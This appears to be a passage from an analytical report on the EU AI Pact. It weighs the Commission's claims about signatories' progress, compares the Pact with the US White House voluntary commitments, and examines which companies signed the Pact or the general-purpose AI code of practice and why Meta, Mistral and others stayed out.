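The webinars averaged more than 5,000 views. That is more than the number of members, so the webinars probably reached people outside the Pact, although one person can account for several views.

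In the same announcement, the Commission states that all signatories had "initiated internal processes" to meet the three core commitments. The 105 reports cannot support this on their own, because they came from fewer than half of the signatories. The Commission may have learned about the rest through workshops or correspondence, but it does not say how. The claim is also modest, because holding a first meeting about a governance strategy would count as initiating a process, whereas the pledge is to adopt a strategy.

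A missing report does not necessarily mean a broken promise, since a company that joined in June 2025, for example, did not have to report until the following summer. Wilhelm and Bellon counted about 130 signatories in November 2024, which is roughly the number of reports due by the time of the announcement. On that basis, at best about four in five of the reports due had been sent. This is a fairly good response for a voluntary scheme, but it suggests that some of the earliest signatories missed the only deadline in the text.

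The Commission's statement that more than half of the signatories went beyond the core commitments is harder to interpret. The December announcement gives human oversight, risk mitigation and transparency about AI-generated content as examples. The European Commission's *AI Pact pledgers' achievements*, a fact page with the same overall figures, instead mentions free training, help for smaller companies and the adaptation of data protection procedures. The European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024) had already reported on the day of the signing that more than half had made additional pledges. The later figure may therefore partly count promises rather than actions.

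Companies made the most progress on AI literacy. They ran awareness campaigns, set up training and wrote guidelines for everyday use of AI, and some of their methods went into a public collection of good practices. Large firms shared tools and expertise with start-ups. But AI literacy was the only core commitment that became a legal duty during the year, so the law may explain more of this progress than the Pact does.

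### How companies kept similar promises in the United States

The Commission's announcement gives only combined results, not results for each company. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined a comparable US scheme company by company. In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government on matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in 2024.

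The researchers broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who find flaws in its systems. They searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

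The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9% for this average, but its scores for individual companies fit only the lower figure.) They did best on watermarking and tracing AI-generated images and sound, with 92%, partly because companies that made no such products passed automatically.

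The study gave no credit for work that a company had not made public, so a company with a low score may still have kept its promise. Some secrecy about how model weights are protected is also reasonable. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to what the White House asked for, so a high score doesn't prove that the commitments changed anything.

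Nine of the 16 companies later signed the AI Pact, and those nine averaged nearly 60% on the American commitments. This is a reason to doubt that "all signatories" of the Pact are equally far along, but we cannot predict from it how well they keep their European pledges, which are different and mostly easier.

Wang and colleagues recommend that voluntary commitments be precise, suited to each type of company and open to public checking. The Pact suits different types of company fairly well, because it separates developers from deployers and lets companies choose the pledges that fit them, but it does badly on precision. On public checking it improves on the White House scheme, which had no reporting system, but the public can learn little about any one signatory from a total of 105 reports. The Commission did invite companies to report publicly at an event in December 2025.

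### Feedback on the law, and how long the Pact will last

Signatories told the AI Office that they needed standards and guidance on time. They also had trouble working out how the AI Act fits with other laws, raising awareness of it inside and outside their organisations, and balancing compliance with innovation. Some worried about how the Act would treat future AI technology.

The Commission says that this feedback, including comments on the cost of compliance, contributed to its proposal for the AI omnibus, but it does not link any particular amendment to the Pact. The amendment that most clearly matches the feedback is the delay to the high-risk rules, which the omnibus justifies partly by the lateness of the standards. The feedback was useful because companies that try to comply early are well placed to notice missing standards. Still, the Commission created the Pact to bring compliance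 forward, then used signatories' complaints to help justify a law that moved some of the deadlines back. heise online noted in 2024 that companies often join such schemes hoping to avoid stricter rules, but there is no evidence that the Pact's signatories had this aim.

The omnibus proposal also affected AI literacy, the subject on which signatories had reported the most progress. A Council of the EU document shows that the Commission wanted to replace companies' duty to ensure AI literacy with a duty on itself and national governments to promote it. The adopted law kept a duty for companies but weakened it, and its wording is now close to that of the pledge.

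Companies can join the Pact until the AI Act "fully applies", but the Commission has not given a date for this. Because the omnibus delayed the last main group of rules, for high-risk systems in products, until August 2028, the Pact could stay open a year longer than planned. Companies still pledge to report only once, after 12 months. A company that signed in September 2024 and reported on time has no further report to make in the two years before the rules for hiring and credit systems take effect.

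## Which companies signed the AI Pact, and why did Meta and others stay out?

More than 230 companies have signed the AI Pact's pledges, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Most signatories are from the EU, and more than two-thirds work in software, IT services, cloud computing or telecoms. Meta and the French AI company Mistral said in September 2024 that they would not sign, although Meta said it might join later. Meta's explanation was that it was busy complying with the AI Act, which is a weak reason given how little extra work the Pact involves. Apple, X, Anthropic and Nvidia have not signed either, but it is less clear that they ever refused.

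### Who signed

The European Commission's public list of signatories had about 250 names in late July 2026. A few are related organisations, such as two PwC companies, or Aleph Alpha and its research arm.

| Type of signatory | Examples |
|---|---|
| AI developers | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha |
| Large companies in other industries | Airbus, Porsche, Scania, Mastercard, Allianz, IKEA |
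| Telecoms operators | Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Telefónica, Vodafone, KPN |
| Consultancies and IT services | Accenture, Capgemini, PwC, Infosys, Wipro |
| Recruitment and staff management | Workday, Beamery, Bullhorn, Adecco |
| Policing, security and identification | Palantir, Axon, IDEMIA Public Security, Corsight AI |
| AI governance and compliance tools | Credo AI, Saidot, Modulos, Naaia.ai |

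Many of the remaining signatories are small firms little known outside their fields, such as Starkdata, the Portuguese company whose representative co-chairs the AI Act's Advisory Forum. Some non-profits and research institutes also signed, although the Commission describes the pledges as a scheme for companies.

Some of these firms had an obvious reason to start early. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the AI Act, so a company like Beamery doesn't need a mapping exercise to know that the strictest rules will cover its main product. Other firms, such as Saidot, sell help with the Act, so being on the list also advertises their services.

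A fact page from the European Commission gives this breakdown:

| | Share of signatories |
|---|---|
| Region | EU 63%, United States 23%, elsewhere 14% |
| Role under the AI Act | Both provider and deployer 63%, deployer only 18%, provider only 14%, neither 5% |
| Sector | Software 37%, IT services 19%, cloud and telecoms 13%, industry and energy 12%, other 19% |

More than three-quarters of the signatories develop AI systems, whereas in the economy as a whole far more organisations use AI than make it. The Commission often points out that signatories come from fields as varied as healthcare and banking, but in its own figures these two and every other sector not named in the table together make up the remaining 19%. The Pact has therefore mostly reached companies that sell technology. These companies would probably have heard about the AI Act anyway, while a hospital or regional bank that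 buys its AI from someone else might have needed the encouragement more.

### The first group and later joiners

Most of the big American technology companies were among the first 115 or so signatories in September 2024, according to press reports from that week. 9to5Mac's *Apple rejects new AI pact in EU* mentions OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Adobe and Snap, and South Korea's Samsung. ETCentric's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI Join the EU’s AI Pact* adds Accenture, Cisco, IBM, Salesforce and the German software company SAP.

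*OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon among first AI Pact signatories* (Kroet, 2024) reports how two of the first signatories explained their decision. Sandro Gianella, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, said that the Pact's core priorities "align with our mission". Snap said that its values and ongoing efforts already matched the aim of the AI Act. Both companies presented the Pact as a description of what they were already doing, which suggests that they did not expect it to change much. OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* says the company signed up to the three core commitments.

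By April 2025 the list of signatories had grown to just over 190, according to *AI-pakten*, a Swedish version of the European Commission's web page on the Pact. Airbus, Porsche, Mastercard, Cohere and Aleph Alpha had signed by then, some or all of them possibly on the first day.

Nearly 60 more names appeared between April 2025 and July 2026. The better-known ones include:

- Equinor, the Norwegian energy company
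- Honor, a Chinese phone maker
- Juniper Networks and Axon from the United States
- HCL, an Indian IT company
- Brittany Ferries
- the British Standards Institution

That is a little under one a week, which roughly fits the European Commission's remark in December 2025 that new signatories were joining every week. The dates are approximate because, according to the Commission, some signatories take time to appear.

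The Pact kept growing, but the large AI companies missing at the start stayed out, and none of the later joiners is a leading developer of general-purpose AI models. Only one signatory listed in April 2025, The AI Solution Group, was gone from the list by July 2026. It is not surprising that so few left, since a company that loses interest in a non-binding pledge can stop working on it without withdrawing.

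### Who refused, and who is only missing

Meta and Mistral are the clearest cases of companies that stayed out. On 24 September 2024, the day before the Commission presented the signatories, a Meta spokesperson said that the company welcomed harmonised EU rules but was "focusing on our compliance work under the AI Act at this time". It could join at a later stage, according to Reuters' *Meta will not immediately join EU's AI Pact ahead of new law* (2024). A longer version of the statement, in The Independent's *Apple and Meta snub AI safety pact*, also warned that the EU could miss a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" if it lost sight of AI's potential for innovation and competition. Meta was still not on the list almost two years later.

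A Mistral spokesperson said the company would not sign the pact, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Spurns EU’s Voluntary AI Safety Pledge Ahead of New Law*, which gave no reason for the decision.

Apple's position is less clear. It may well have decided against the Pact, but the reports whose headlines said it had rejected or refused the Pact contain no such statement from the company. Apple said that it was working directly with the EU authorities, according to Neowin's *Apple, Meta refuse to join EU's AI Pact*, which relays a report by Politico. AppleInsider noted that Apple had not yet explained why it hadn't joined.

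The evidence on X is weaker still. Bustamante (2024), in *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission's AI Pact*, writes that all three companies decided not to sign and were sceptical about the EU's AI laws, but quotes none of them. Bustamante also wrongly claims that the Pact requires signatories to prohibit certain biometric systems, which is a rule in the AI Act and not one of the pledges.

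The Independent noted that Anthropic and TikTok had also not signed, and ETCentric added Nvidia and the music service Spotify. None of the four was on the list of signatories in July 2026, and neither was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The list doesn't show whether these companies turned the Pact down or never seriously considered it.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier urged all companies to sign and expected more to do so over time, but added, as Bustamante reports, that "these are private companies and they are entitled to make their own decisions". The Commission had reacted more sharply in 2023, when X, then called Twitter, left the EU's voluntary code of practice on disinformation and Thierry Breton tweeted that "you can run but you can't hide".

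### Do the explanations hold up?

Meta's explanation is not very convincing. Google and Microsoft had to comply with the same law, and they signed. The Pact's three core commitments are also early steps toward compliance, so Meta was presumably doing most of what they require. The main extra task would have been a single progress report. Since Meta gave this reason, the EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk systems by at least a year, giving the company more time to join.

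Bloomberg offered a technical explanation. Meta released its Llama models openly, so other developers could adapt them with relatively little control from Meta, which could make the risks harder to map. Mistral also releases open models, so the explanation fits both companies that declined.

The argument fits the text of the Pact less well. A signatory maps only the AI systems it provides or deploys. If a recruitment firm builds a CV-screening tool on Llama and sells it, that firm is the provider and has to map the tool. Meta would have to map its own products, such as its AI assistant, and only as far as feasible. The pledges also leave the duties of model makers mostly to codes of practice. The optional pledge to identify foreseeable risks might have been more awkward for Meta, but it could have signed the Pact without making that pledge. Google, Microsoft and IBM signed even though they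 have released open models too. Bloomberg does not attribute the argument to Meta or Mistral.

Meta's wider quarrel with European regulation may explain why it did not want to lend its name to a Commission campaign, though this is a guess, and Meta did not give this reason in its statement on the Pact. In July 2024 it said that it would delay its next generation of models in the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". It had also paused the launch of its AI assistant in Europe after a ruling by the Irish data protection authority on the use of people's data to train its models. Joining the Pact would not have made regulation less predictable, because the pledges are not binding and mostly follow a law that the EU had already adopted.

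Bloomberg pointed out that companies would face no consequences for staying out, so a company needed only a weak reason to refuse. Because this was equally true for every company, it cannot explain why Meta refused and Google didn't.

Companies also had some reasons to sign. Ceyhun Pehlivan, a lawyer at Linklaters, told Bloomberg that signatories would build trust with customers, investors and regulators, while holdouts might face peer pressure. Bloomberg wrote that signing could help a company avoid clashes with the EU. Neowin suggested that Apple and Meta risked delays to their AI products in Europe, or tougher oversight. But signing the Pact does not affect whether a company may sell a product in the EU, and the AI Act applies to signatories and non-signatories alike.

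Most of the companies that stayed out have signed other voluntary pledges, so a general dislike of such pledges can't explain their absence. Meta, Apple, Anthropic and Nvidia had all signed the White House commitments. In November 2026 Anthropic and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, French president Emmanuel Macron's initiative, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the initiative is too weak. The following month Anthropic and Nvidia were among the companies that signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten British principles for responsible AI development, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

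The simplest explanation is that some companies saw little to gain from signing. Publicity and access to the AI Office are more useful to a small software firm than to Meta or Apple, which have their own lawyers and lobbyists in Brussels. This would also explain why the same companies behaved differently in 2025, when the EU offered them something more valuable.

### The Pact and the code of practice

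The Commission published the code of practice for general-purpose AI models on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the AI Act's duties for those models began to apply. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last one matters only to the few companies that make the most advanced models. Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories in August, including Mistral. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, plus xAI for one chapter, without explaining the lower number.

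| Company | AI Pact, July 2026 | Code of practice, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Not listed | Signed |
| Mistral | Not listed; said in 2024 that it would not sign | Signed |
| xAI | Not listed | Safety and security chapter only |
| Meta | Not listed; said in 2024 that it might join later | Not listed; refused in 2025 |

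Nine of the 21 full signatories of the code have also signed the Pact, so a company's decision on one is a poor guide to its decision on the other. One reason is that the code is for companies that make general-purpose models, while the Pact is mainly about AI systems and the people who use them. Airbus and Mastercard can sign the Pact, but the code doesn't apply to them unless they start offering such models of their own.

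The other reason is that signing the code brings legal benefits that the Pact doesn't offer. The Commission accepts the code as a way for model makers to show that they meet their binding duties under the AI Act. Developers that follow it have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance another way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signatories of the code also have their own taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, so a company like Anthropic already has the regular contact that the Pact would have offered it.

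Mistral turned down the Pact but signed the code once the duties were about to bind it. ETCentric, citing TechCrunch, describes the company as one of the AI Act's fiercest critics. According to TechInformed, xAI signed only the part of the code it could accept and called the rest "overreach", so it must show in other ways that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. TechInformed also reported that no Chinese company had signed the code. The Pact's Chinese signatories, including Lenovo and Honor, are better known for their devices than for their AI models.

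Meta is the only company in the table that refused both the Pact and the code, and it gave a different reason each time. In 2024 it said the timing was wrong. In July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, criticized the code's content, saying it created legal uncertainty and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reported. That criticism would be hard to make of the Pact, whose pledges are mostly less demanding than the Act.
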